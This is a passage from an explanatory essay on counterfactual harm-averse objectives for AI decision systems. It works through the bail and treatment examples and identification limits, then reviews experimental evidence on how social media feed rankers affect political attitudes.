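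The definition also gives up the distinction that motivated harm penalties. Neither of the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared is harmful in the interventionist sense, because both raise the survival rate, even though the second kills some patients who would have lived untreated. If a test for the fatal allergy became available, the second treatment would count as harmful for patients who tested positive, even though the drug would act on them exactly as before. It is odd for a description of the drug's effects to depend on whether a test exists, although this dependence is sensible when judging the doctor's decision.

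### The axioms and what they apply to

Koch and colleagues reply to the charge of incoherence with a theorem. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions for consistent preferences between risky prospects:

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
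- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same lottery with B in place of A.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. This theorem applies to prospects, which are usually probability distributions over what actually happens. Koch and colleagues instead use distributions over combinations of the action, the person's features and all of the person's potential outcomes, including those that never occur. The theorem holds for any finite list of results, so it holds for these combinations. Someone who maximises the expected value of a harm-averse utility function therefore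 meets all four conditions.

To get back to ordinary utility, Koch and colleagues have to add a fifth condition, which requires indifference between two prospects with the same action, features and distribution of actual outcomes, whatever would have happened otherwise. The critics accept something like this condition and the defenders reject it. The condition is a claim about what matters, and rejecting it isn't self-contradictory.

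An invented case shows the disagreement. A standard treatment saves a quarter of patients. A new drug saves half, independently of who would have survived on the standard treatment, so an eighth of all patients die on the new drug but would have lived on the standard treatment. With the standard treatment as the default and λ = 3, the new drug scores 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8, below the standard treatment's 1/4. Suppose there is also a perfect cure, and the hospital gives it to a random third of patients and the standard treatment to the rest. This also saves half of all patients, but it harms nobody and scores 1/2.

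If we describe outcomes only by who survives, the new drug is the same prospect as a lottery between the cure and the standard treatment, because the odds are the same. Yet the two get different scores, and the drug ranks below both the cure and the standard treatment, which violates independence. If we also describe who would have lived otherwise, the drug and the lottery are different prospects. Koch and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

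Koch and colleagues deal with the tuberculosis cycle in a similar way. "Strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are different prospects because they involve different comparisons. There are six such prospects, and the number of patients who do better is enough to rank them, from 25 for no treatment instead of weak antibiotics down to 11 for the reverse. The cycle appears only when one drops the comparison and calls both of the prospects quoted above "strong antibiotics", which Koch and colleagues call projecting the preferences onto realised outcomes.

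This is correct, but it is a weaker defence than it may sound, because almost any series of choices becomes consistent if the description of each option includes what the person turned down. The doctor who considers two treatments at a time still cycles through them and pays the fees. Koch and colleagues themselves restate an earlier result that limits such choosers. If a rule compares options in pairs, does not depend on which one is listed first, and avoids cycles however the outcomes are correlated, it must make the same choices as an ordinary utility function.

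The theorem also assumes that a joint distribution of potential outcomes exists. Koch and colleagues show that it holds whether the outcomes are fixed or partly random. But Dawid and Senn doubt that the joint distribution describes anything real, and an axiom about preferences cannot show whether it does.

Koch and colleagues also argue that people have preferences about what would have happened. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so no utility that depends only on the money can produce both choices, but one that includes regret over the option not taken can. This is some evidence that people care about what would have happened, though it does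 not show that an AI system should.

### One default for all the options

A doctor can avoid the cycle by comparing all three options with the same default. Each option then has a single score, and a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle. The table shows, for each option, the number of the 36 tuberculosis patients who are better off than under the default minus the number who are worse off, again assuming independence.

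| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | +6 | −14 |
| Strong antibiotics | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| Weak antibiotics | +14 | −6 | 0 |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but each puts a different option first. Strong antibiotics are better than weak ones if the default is no treatment, and worse if the default is strong antibiotics, even though every patient would respond to each drug in the same way under either default. Koch and colleagues call such rankings context-dependent. The default can determine which option ranks first even when nobody is allowed to choose the default itself. If the law required doctors to treat tuberculosis, a doctor who still measured harm against no treatment would prescribe the strong drug because of how it compares with a forbidden option.

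### Where this leaves the dispute

Critics have shown that adding harm aversion to an objective is not always safe. It can give everyone a worse chance of survival without protecting anyone in particular, and a rule that compares options two at a time by counting who gains and who loses can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that, when the outcome is death, "more people will die" in general under a harm-averse policy than under one that minimises deaths. Defenders have shown that someone who accepts these drawbacks need not be inconsistent, as long as they compare all the options at once and there are at least probabilities of what would have happened to each person.

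Koch and colleagues conclude that statisticians should work out the best decision for a given utility and let others choose the utility. This is reasonable advice for a statistician helping one patient. Sarvet and Stensrud are more worried about public policy, where a counterfactual objective "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics" because people who doubt that response types exist are also affected by the results. If a court releases all 42 arrestees to spare five of them, it can measure the extra rearrest in an experiment, but it can never identify the five.

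## What even a perfect experiment cannot reveal

The court could not even learn from an experiment that there are five. Suppose it flips a coin to decide between release and bail for a very large number of arrestees like the original 42. The coin makes the two groups alike, so each group's success rate is the rate everyone would have under that decision, which is 35 in 42 on release and 36 in 42 under bail. But nobody's file contains both Y(release) and Y(bail), so the court still can't learn how many people would succeed under both decisions.

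Let h be the number of people in every 42 whom bail harms, meaning those who avoid rearrest only if released. Of the 35 who avoid rearrest if released, 35 − h also avoid it under bail. Since 36 avoid rearrest under bail, bail must help 36 − (35 − h) = 1 + h people. The remaining 6 − h are rearrested under either decision. None of these numbers can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 6.

| Avoids rearrest | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 6 |
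|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 35 | 34 | 30 | 29 |
| Only under bail | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Only if released | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Under neither | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In general, if p₀ is the success rate under the default action and p₁ the rate under the alternative, the share of people whom switching harms lies between

max{0, p₀ − p₁} and min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

The lower limit holds because any fall in the success rate means that at least that share of people were harmed. The upper limit holds because a harmed person must succeed under the default and fail under the alternative, so the number harmed cannot exceed the number who succeed under the default or the number who fail under the alternative. These limits are too wide to distinguish the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. Half of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment, so each treatment could harm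 anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients and still produce the same trial results.

The same gap affects a common medical statistic, the "number needed to treat", which is how many people doctors must treat on average to prevent one bad outcome. Researchers usually calculate it as 1 divided by the difference in success rates, which for bail gives 42. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that "prevent" is a counterfactual verb, so the divisor should be the share of people who benefit. Bail helps between 1 and 7 people in 42, so the correct figure is somewhere between 6 and 42.

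The judge's best decision can depend on h. Under the scoring rule from the Russian roulette example, preventing a rearrest counts half as much as causing one. Compared with release, bail for everyone then scores

½(1 + h) − h = ½(1 − h).

Bail wins only if it harms fewer than 1 person in 42, and the experiment allows for anything from 0 to 6.

A judge with very little harm aversion can still decide. If causing a rearrest counts k times as much as preventing one, bail is better whenever (k − 1)h is less than 1. This is true for every possible h when k is below 7/6. For any higher k, the answer depends on h, which cannot be determined from the experiment.

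### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this gap is normal. By their causal hierarchy theorem, knowing all the answers to one of Pearl's three kinds of question almost never settles all the questions of the next kind. For almost any structural causal model, another model predicts the same result for every possible experiment but gives a different answer to some counterfactual question. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

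In the arrestee example, one can build the second model by choosing one person who would avoid rearrest with or without bail and another who would be rearrested with or without bail, then swapping their outcomes under bail. Bail now harms the first person and helps the second, but the number of successes under each decision is unchanged. Each such swap raises h by one.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give a more extreme example. Half of all patients recover, with or without a treatment. In one model, the treatment does nothing. In the other, half of the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. No trial could favour one model over the other, but they disagree about a patient who dies after taking the treatment. The first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second that the patient would have lived without it.

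There are exceptions. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, experiments with the switch also settle what would have happened on any past occasion, though people are rarely so predictable. The theorem also allows particular counterfactuals to be identified. If nobody under bail were ever rearrested, for example, the upper limit on h would be zero. Assumptions about the mechanism can also make up for missing data, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. They add that without such assumptions, neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power helps. Without them, a highly capable AI system with unlimited trial results would be in the same position as the court.

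### Objectives that an experiment can evaluate

Some objectives that refer to unrealised outcomes avoid this problem. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which ones. They take for granted that such objectives are rational, which their companion paper defends, and write them as losses to minimise. They assume "strong ignorability", which has two parts:

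- **No confounding.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
- **Overlap.** Every decision has some chance of being made for every kind of person.

A well-run randomised trial meets both conditions by design. A loss is additive if it has the form

loss(d) = c(Y(0), …, Y(k)) + w₀(d, Y(0)) + … + wₖ(d, Y(k)).

Here d is the decision, and each w depends on the decision and a single potential outcome. The term c can depend on all the potential outcomes together, but not on the decision. Koch and Imai prove that, under strong ignorability, data identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. These differences are enough to choose a policy. Data identify the expected loss itself only if the loss can also be written without c.

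Additivity is enough because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The average of each w depends only on the success rate under one decision, and c cancels when comparing two policies. The swap above shows why additivity is also necessary when there are two decisions. A swap leaves all the data unchanged, so it must also leave the comparison between the decisions unchanged. Under the judge's scoring rule, however, each swap lowers the score of bail by half a point, because it adds one harm and one benefit. The swap would not change the score if harms and benefits counted equally, but then the rule would just count successes.

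Koch and Imai's main example has three options: release, supervision (such as electronic monitoring) and detention, which is assumed to prevent all crime. Of every 100 arrestees in their invented population, 40 would commit no crime if released and 45 would commit none under supervision. The loss is 1 for each crime, 0.03 for each person supervised and 0.3 for each person detained. If only these losses count, the judge should detain everyone.

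The judge also has two counterfactual concerns. The first is needless harshness, which is using a stricter measure than the person required. Suppose the judge adds 0.04 for supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released. For detaining someone, the judge adds 0.4 for each milder option that would have worked. The second concern is causing a crime. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 when a released person commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, or when a supervised person commits one that release would have prevented. Let s be the number of people in 100 who would commit a crime if supervised but not if released.

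| Expected loss per 100 arrestees | Release | Supervision | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Cost of the measure | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Needless harshness | 0 | 1.6 | 34 |
| Total so far | 60 | 59.6 | 64 |
| Causing a crime | 2.5 + s/2 | s/2 | 0 |

The penalty for needless harshness is additive, so to calculate it for detention, the judge needs to know only how many people would commit no crime if released and how many would commit none under supervision. A trial measures both, and the penalty is 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 45 = 34. Including the penalty changes the best decision from detention to supervision.

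The penalty for causing a crime depends on two outcomes of the same person, so it is not additive. The two success rates are consistent with any s from 0 to 40. Supervision has the lowest total loss if s is below 8.8, and detention does if s is higher. In Koch and Imai's population s is 20, but a judge who had only the trial results could not know that.

Koch and Imai prove that with only two options, every additive loss leads to the same choices as some ordinary loss. Suppose the judge chooses between release and bail and adds a penalty r for giving bail to someone who would have avoided rearrest on release. The judge would make the same choices by instead subtracting r from the loss of release whenever a released person avoids rearrest. This rule depends only on what actually happened. So when there are two options, a trial cannot evaluate any harm penalty that changes their ranking in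 a way no ordinary utility could.

The translation fails for the three-way choice because a person's prospects on release count ten times as heavily against detention as against supervision. An ordinary loss compares supervision with detention using only the outcomes of those two options.

Before collecting any data, designers can check whether a loss is additive by solving a set of linear equations, one for each combination of a decision and a set of potential outcomes. With yes-or-no outcomes, there are 24 equations for three decisions and 10,240 for ten.

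### Assuming that bail never backfires

The easiest way to get a definite answer is to assume that h is zero. Bail then helps exactly 1 person in 42. Koch and Imai show that if outcomes are yes-or-no and the decisions can be ordered so that nobody does worse under a later one, every counterfactual loss becomes additive. The assumption would solve the judge's problem by making the harm penalty zero, so it would do little to help someone who is worried about harm. It is also hard to believe in the case of bail, since even a short detention can make someone lose a job or a home.

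Mueller and Pearl describe a test that can refute the assumption that bail harms nobody, but passing it is only weak evidence for the assumption. If the assumption is true, the success rate under the court's usual practice must lie between the experimental rates for release and bail. Under the judge's old age rule, 35 of the 42 people avoided rearrest, which is at the bottom of the range of 35 to 36. The assumption therefore passes, although bail harms five people in the original table.

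### Recording more about people

Another approach is to group people by their recorded characteristics, work out limits on the number harmed in each group, and add them up. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits of this kind and a method for estimating them. The estimated limits are still valid, though wider, when most of the method's intermediate estimates are wrong. Kallus calls the number of people harmed "unknowable" and considers it a merit that the method gives limits rather than a single figure.

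More detail does not always narrow the range. Given the success rates in each age group, bail harms between 0 and 5 of the arrestees under 25 and 0 or 1 of the older ones, so the total is still 0 to 6. Dividing by age is still useful because it allows the rule that the verifier accepted, which is to release the younger arrestees and set bail for the older ones. This rule scores half a point more than releasing everyone if bail harms none of the older arrestees, and the same if it harms one, so it can't do worse.

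A characteristic that separates people more sharply would also narrow the limits. Suppose 21 of the arrestees have jobs, and all 21 would succeed on release but only 16 under bail. Of the 21 without jobs, 14 would succeed on release and 20 under bail. Bail then harms exactly five of the people with jobs and at most one of the others, so h is 5 or 6. This information would also help a judge who only counts successes, because releasing the people with jobs and setting bail for the rest gives 41 successes out of 42.

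Dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer cases in each. Outcomes with more than two levels, such as scores on a welfare index, add to the difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud cite several studies in which the limits for such outcomes are often too wide to tell whether a treatment helps more people than it harms, unless researchers add strong, untestable assumptions.

### Learning from what people choose

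Mueller and Pearl combine a trial with a survey of what people do when they can choose for themselves. Their invented example includes the men from Dawid and Senn's ethical objection and women whose trial results are almost the same. Based on the trial alone, the drug could harm between 0% and 21% of either sex. In the survey, 70% of each sex choose the drug, but the results differ between men and women.

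| Survivors per 1,000 people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: everyone takes the drug | 489 | 490 |
| Trial: no one takes it | 210 | 210 |
| Survey: the 700 who choose the drug | 189 | 490 |
| Survey: the 300 who avoid it | 210 | 210 |

If every man took the drug, 490 would survive. The men who choose it account for all 490, so none of the men who avoid it would survive with it. But 210 of those who avoid it survive without it, so the drug would kill those 210. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose the drug would survive without it, so it saves the 490 who survive with it. The drug therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%.

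If no woman took the drug, 210 would survive, all of them women who avoid it when given the choice. None of the women who choose the drug would survive without it, so it cannot harm them. If every woman took it, 489 would survive, including 189 of those who choose it. The other 300 are all the women who avoid it, so it harms none of them either. The drug therefore benefits 27.9% of women and harms none.

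The survey is informative here because of confounding, which usually makes surveys of this kind unreliable. People's choices reflect characteristics that the trial did not record and that also affect how they respond to the drug. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, the survey would have added nothing to the trial's results.

The calculation assumes that people respond to the drug in the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it, and that the trial and the survey cover the same population. Mueller and Pearl admit that clinical researchers rarely rely on these assumptions, because taking part in a trial changes people's expectations and trials select healthier patients. They also chose the numbers to give exact answers, whereas real data usually give a range. Dawid and Senn work through a variant with different survey figures for men, in which the upper and lower limits are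 no longer equal.

Critics object that a survey which reveals harm also helps people who ignore counterfactuals. For example, an ordinary comparison of survival rates is enough to support the policy of following each man's preference. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) reports a proof that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the approaches with and without counterfactuals always agree on whether there is harm if they use the same information. However, a harm penalty also requires the amount of harm, which this agreement does not provide.

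The judge's old records do not help the court in this way, because combining them with the experiment still leaves h between 0 and 6. Suppose instead that judges who relied on their impressions of each arrestee achieved 40 successes in 42. Bail for everyone produces only 36, so bail would harm at least four people, who would avoid rearrest under the judges' decisions but be rearrested under bail. The court would then have good reason to let the judges keep deciding and to be wary of an AI system that sees only the file.

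### Choosing without knowing how many

When the range remains wide, the court needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Dawid and Senn mention Ang Li and Judea Pearl's suggestion to use the midpoint of the limits. For the arrestees this is h = 3, so under this rule the judge would release everyone. But the data don't make 3 more likely than 0 or 6, so using the midpoint is another assumption.

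A more cautious approach is to compare the worst results that the limits allow. Kallus's limits can be used for this, and Koch and Imai also cite a 2024 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses limits of this kind with a loss that treats killing a patient as worse than failing to save one. If release scores 0, bail scores between −2.5 and 0.5 for the 42 arrestees, so release has the better worst case. By choosing release, the court accepts one extra rearrest to avoid the risk of causing up to six.

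This reasoning depends on an apparently harmless detail of the scoring. In Koch and colleagues' version of the roulette rule, release earns one point for each person bail would have harmed, and bail earns half a point for each person it helps. The difference between the two decisions is still ½(1 − h). But release now scores h, which is 0 at worst, and bail scores ½(1 + h), which is 0.5 at worst. Bail therefore has the better worst case, even though the judge's preferences for any known h are the same.

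Koch and Imai observe that a term that is the same for every decision can affect worst-case choices in this way, but not choices based on minimax regret. Regret is the gap between a decision's score and the score of the best decision given the true h. The largest possible regret is 2.5 for bail, when h is 6, and 0.5 for release, when h is 0. A court that must treat all arrestees alike should therefore release them. If it may use a lottery, it can reduce the largest possible regret slightly, to about 0.42, by setting bail for one arrestee in six at random, though few courts would want to explain this to the arrestees selected.

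Minimax regret still depends on the default action. So far, the court has measured harm relative to release. If bail is already standard practice, releasing everyone harms the 1 + h people who succeed only under bail and helps the h who succeed only if released. Release then scores ½h − (1 + h), which is negative for every possible h, so the court should keep bail. Two courts with the same arrestees, data and aversion to harm would each keep the policy they started with.

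## Estimating effects in real social data

The court's experiment measured the success rate under each decision, but it could not show how many people bail harms. An interventional objective needs only averages like the success rate. In most social systems, even averages are hard to learn because people choose their own circumstances, affect one another and react to new policies. Social media ranking is a good test case because several groups of researchers have changed the order of people's feeds and measured the effect on their political attitudes.

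### Turning a survey measure into a score

Platforms rank posts mostly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and comments. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different kind of score, the societal objective function, which adapts a measure that social scientists have already tested so that a ranking algorithm can optimise it.

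Jia and colleagues began with a survey measure of eight anti-democratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. The survey measures a person's own attitudes, so the team rewrote it as instructions for judging how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Each attitude gets 1 to 3 points, so totals range from 8 to 24. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely.

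In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of seven conditions. Six groups read 60 posts on a mock platform, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers reversed these ratings so that higher scores meant more animosity.

| Feed | Animosity, compared with the engagement feed |
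|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Equal mix of political sides | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving the worst posts down reduced animosity, but so did showing the newest posts first, which requires no score. The people who saw nothing had the least animosity. On this evidence, a system told only to minimise animosity would do best by showing an empty feed. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, although that is one of the eight attitudes in the score.

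Researchers cannot rate every post by hand, so Jia and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4. Its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals. GPT-4 agreed well with the human raters on most of the eight parts, but no better than chance on support for undemocratic practices. In another experiment, with 558 people, a feed ranked by GPT-4's scores reduced animosity by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the hand-rated feed had. Current models would probably rate the posts more accurately.

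### A post's score and its effect on readers

Better ratings would not settle what a feed does to people. The ranker minimises the scores of the posts near the top. The designers want to minimise

E[animosity | do(ranking rule)],

which is a fact about readers. Whether lowering one lowers the other is a causal claim that needs its own test. It also differs from the aim of the path-specific recommenders described earlier, whose designers wanted changes in people left out of the objective.

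The test by Jia and colleagues lasted about seven minutes per person, on a platform used only in the study. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on X, in a study that *Science* published in 2025. In the summer before the 2024 US election, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

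After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another for a week, and each group had its own controls. Users who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each shift is about as large as three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The 95% confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second), so the true effects could be much smaller. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards.

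Attitudes did not change in proportion to exposure. Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by only 23% in the second, yet the two groups' attitudes shifted by similar amounts. Some of this may be chance, and the added posts agreed with the user's own politics. Still, a ranker built on the assumption that every flagged post does the same damage could badly misestimate the effect of removing one.

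Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and broader test. Over six months around the same election, they compared five alternative rankers with the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X in a study of 9,386 people. On average, the rankers reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. Users also reported somewhat worse experiences, and the researchers detected no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

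Individual rankers did not always have the effects their designers intended. One added posts from reliable news outlets to increase people's knowledge of the news. Knowledge did not measurably improve, but hostility fell by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction of the five. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Its effect on hostility was not statistically significant, even though it seems a more direct way to reduce hostility.

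Other recent work lets users choose the score that ranks their feeds. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents classifiers for 78 values, from compassion to humour, that people can turn up or down in their X feeds. For the 12 values checked, a language model agreed with human annotators 81% of the time about whether a post expressed the value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory also describes which values conflict. In blind comparisons, participants could tell the feed ranked by their chosen values from their usual one, though less easily when they had combined several values.

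These experiments test whether the feed matches the request. Someone who asks for more posts about caring can check that they got them. Neither paper's experiments test whether reading those posts makes that person more caring, or happier with the platform a year later.

### Friends who are alike

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, while platforms already have records of what billions of users saw and did. A platform might therefore try to estimate from its records whether seeing a friend share a hostile post makes a person share one too.

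Let half the users enjoy outrage and half not. Outrage-lovers share a hostile post in 40% of weeks and the others in 10%, and nobody influences anybody. Friendships form only between people of the same type. If your friend shared a hostile post last week, there is an 80% chance that you both love outrage, because 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If your friend did not, the chance is 40%. Your own probability of sharing this week is therefore

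0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%

in the first case and

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 22%

in the second. The records show an apparent influence of 12 percentage points where the true effect is zero.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011), Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas prove that this problem is general. If some unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave, data on the network cannot separate influence from similarity. Watching people over time does not help by itself, because the trait affects behaviour in every period. Researchers would have to record the trait, or enough about people to stand in for it.

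Adjusting observational data can sometimes remove most of the bias in estimates of social effects. In *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects*, Dean Eckles and Eytan Bakshy compared estimates from Facebook's records with a very large randomised experiment on how people pass on what their friends share. The unadjusted estimates overstated the influence of friends by 320%. Adjusting for demographics barely helped. Adjusting for how often someone had done much the same thing before removed 91% of the error, and adding more than 3,700 other past behaviours raised that to over 97%.

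Statistical adjustment has worked less well in advertising. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer tested whether it could reproduce the results of 663 Facebook experiments without the randomisation, using over 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes early in a customer's path to a purchase, the typical campaign raised the outcome by 29%, but the better of the two adjustment methods estimated 83%. For outcomes at the end of the path, the figures were 5% and 24%.

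The difference is probably because the advertising system chooses who sees an ad based on its own predictions of how people will respond. Anyone estimating the ad's effect from the records has to correct for that choice. Feed ranking works in much the same way, so a platform that estimated its ranker's effects from its own logs should expect errors closer to those for advertising. Eckles and Bakshy's method also depends on a history of similar behaviour, which nobody has for a new kind of post or feature.

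### Jobs taken from someone else

Randomisation removes confounding, but a trial can still estimate the wrong effect. For example, an AI system might be deciding how many people should get help with their job applications in a town with 100 job seekers and 25 vacancies. The help makes people more competitive but doesn't create any jobs.

| Who finds work | Nobody gets help | Half get help | Everyone gets help |
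|---|---|---|---|
| People with help | – | 15 of 50 | 25 of 100 |
| People without help | 25 of 100 | 10 of 50 | – |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A trial helps a random half of 100 people, and 30% of those helped get work, compared with 20% of the rest. A system using this difference would predict 10 more jobs from helping all 100 people than from helping no one, but doing so would add none.

To see what went wrong, write Y(d, s) for a person's outcome, where d is whether that person gets help and s is the share of everyone who does. The trial measures

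E[Y(1, ½)] − E[Y(0, ½)] = 10 percentage points,

whereas the objective depends on

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)] = 0.

Both are averages over interventions, and both are perfectly well defined. The ordinary notation Y(1) and Y(0) hides the difference between them.

Something close to this happened in France, where Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a programme to help young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). They randomly chose what share of job seekers in each market would be offered help, from none to all, and then randomly chose who would get the offer. They could then compare job seekers without help in markets where many others had it with job seekers in markets where nobody had it. After eight months, people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last,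 and they came partly at the expense of job seekers without help, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

Creators on social media compete for readers' limited time. If a platform tests a boost for some creators, part of their extra audience comes from creators in the control group, so the test exaggerates the gain. A test on readers can understate the effect, because someone who has become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which benefits friends outside the trial. The participants in the study by Stray and colleagues were too thinly spread to change the platforms around them, so the study estimates E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)]. Stray and colleagues say that the design cannot measure the effect of changing everyone's feed. They expect that this would reduce hostility more, which is plausible for readers, but nobody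 has tested it.

### The 2020 election studies

Meta and academics ran the largest set of feed experiments during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) cut politically like-minded sources' share of posts from 54% to 36% for part of a sample of 23,377 users, and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. Allcott and colleagues (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025) removed political advertisements for six weeks, with the same result.

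These studies found no effect, though they were probably precise enough to detect one as large as Stray and colleagues found. For hostility between parties, Nyhan and colleagues say their sample could detect a change of 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.027 in the later study. The results may differ because the experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues changed who the posts came from, whereas the later rankers mostly selected posts by their content. The platforms and years were also different.

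Facebook's algorithm could still have affected politics despite these results. Most participants had used the platform for years before the experiments started, and three months of seeing about a third fewer like-minded posts may not have reversed any effects of seeing such posts for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure such cumulative effects, although they found no difference between new and long-standing users.

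An experiment on X provides some direct evidence of lasting effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

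The accounts people followed help explain this. The algorithm led its new users to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so switching back doesn't restore the old feed. People had chosen their original setting, so the two groups may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But if this explanation is right, the effect of an intervention depends on a user's history, and turning the algorithm off is a poor substitute for never having turned it on. A designer choosing a default action would face the same distinction between stopping now and never having started.

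The platform can also change while researchers are studying it. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election, during the chronological-feed experiment. Many people in the control group were therefore using an unusual version of the algorithm, designed to show less untrustworthy news.

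Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period of the changes. If the changes caused that whole drop and it applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). This is a rough limit, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their dates only partly overlap. It also concerns only what people saw, and does not show that their attitudes would have changed under the ordinary algorithm.

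An AI system that takes its objective from such an experiment relies on a comparison with a feed that no longer exists, because Meta later withdrew the emergency measures. The public still does not know when most of them took effect.

### Writers who learn the rule

A ranking rule that works in a trial may stop working once its success leads to wider use, because people adapt to it. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Equations estimated from past behaviour reflect the choices people made under past policies. For instance, firms' response to an investment tax credit depends on how long they expect it to last. A government that changes the policy also changes those expectations, and so changes the equation it was using to predict the result.

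An invented example shows how this affects a ranker. A platform moves political posts down if they reach a threshold on a ten-point hostility score. There are 600 civil posts with scores spread evenly from 0 to 6, and 200 hostile posts that all score 8. In a trial on 1% of readers, writers don't notice the rule and write as before. When the platform applies the rule to everyone, hostile writers replace insults with sarcasm, which lowers a post's score by up to 3 points without making it any less hostile. They do this only if it gets the post below the threshold.

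| Threshold | Mistakes in the trial | Mistakes once writers react |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 200 hostile posts missed |
| 6 | None | 200 hostile posts missed |
| 5 | 100 civil posts moved down | 100 civil posts moved down |
| 4 | 200 civil posts moved down | 200 civil posts moved down |

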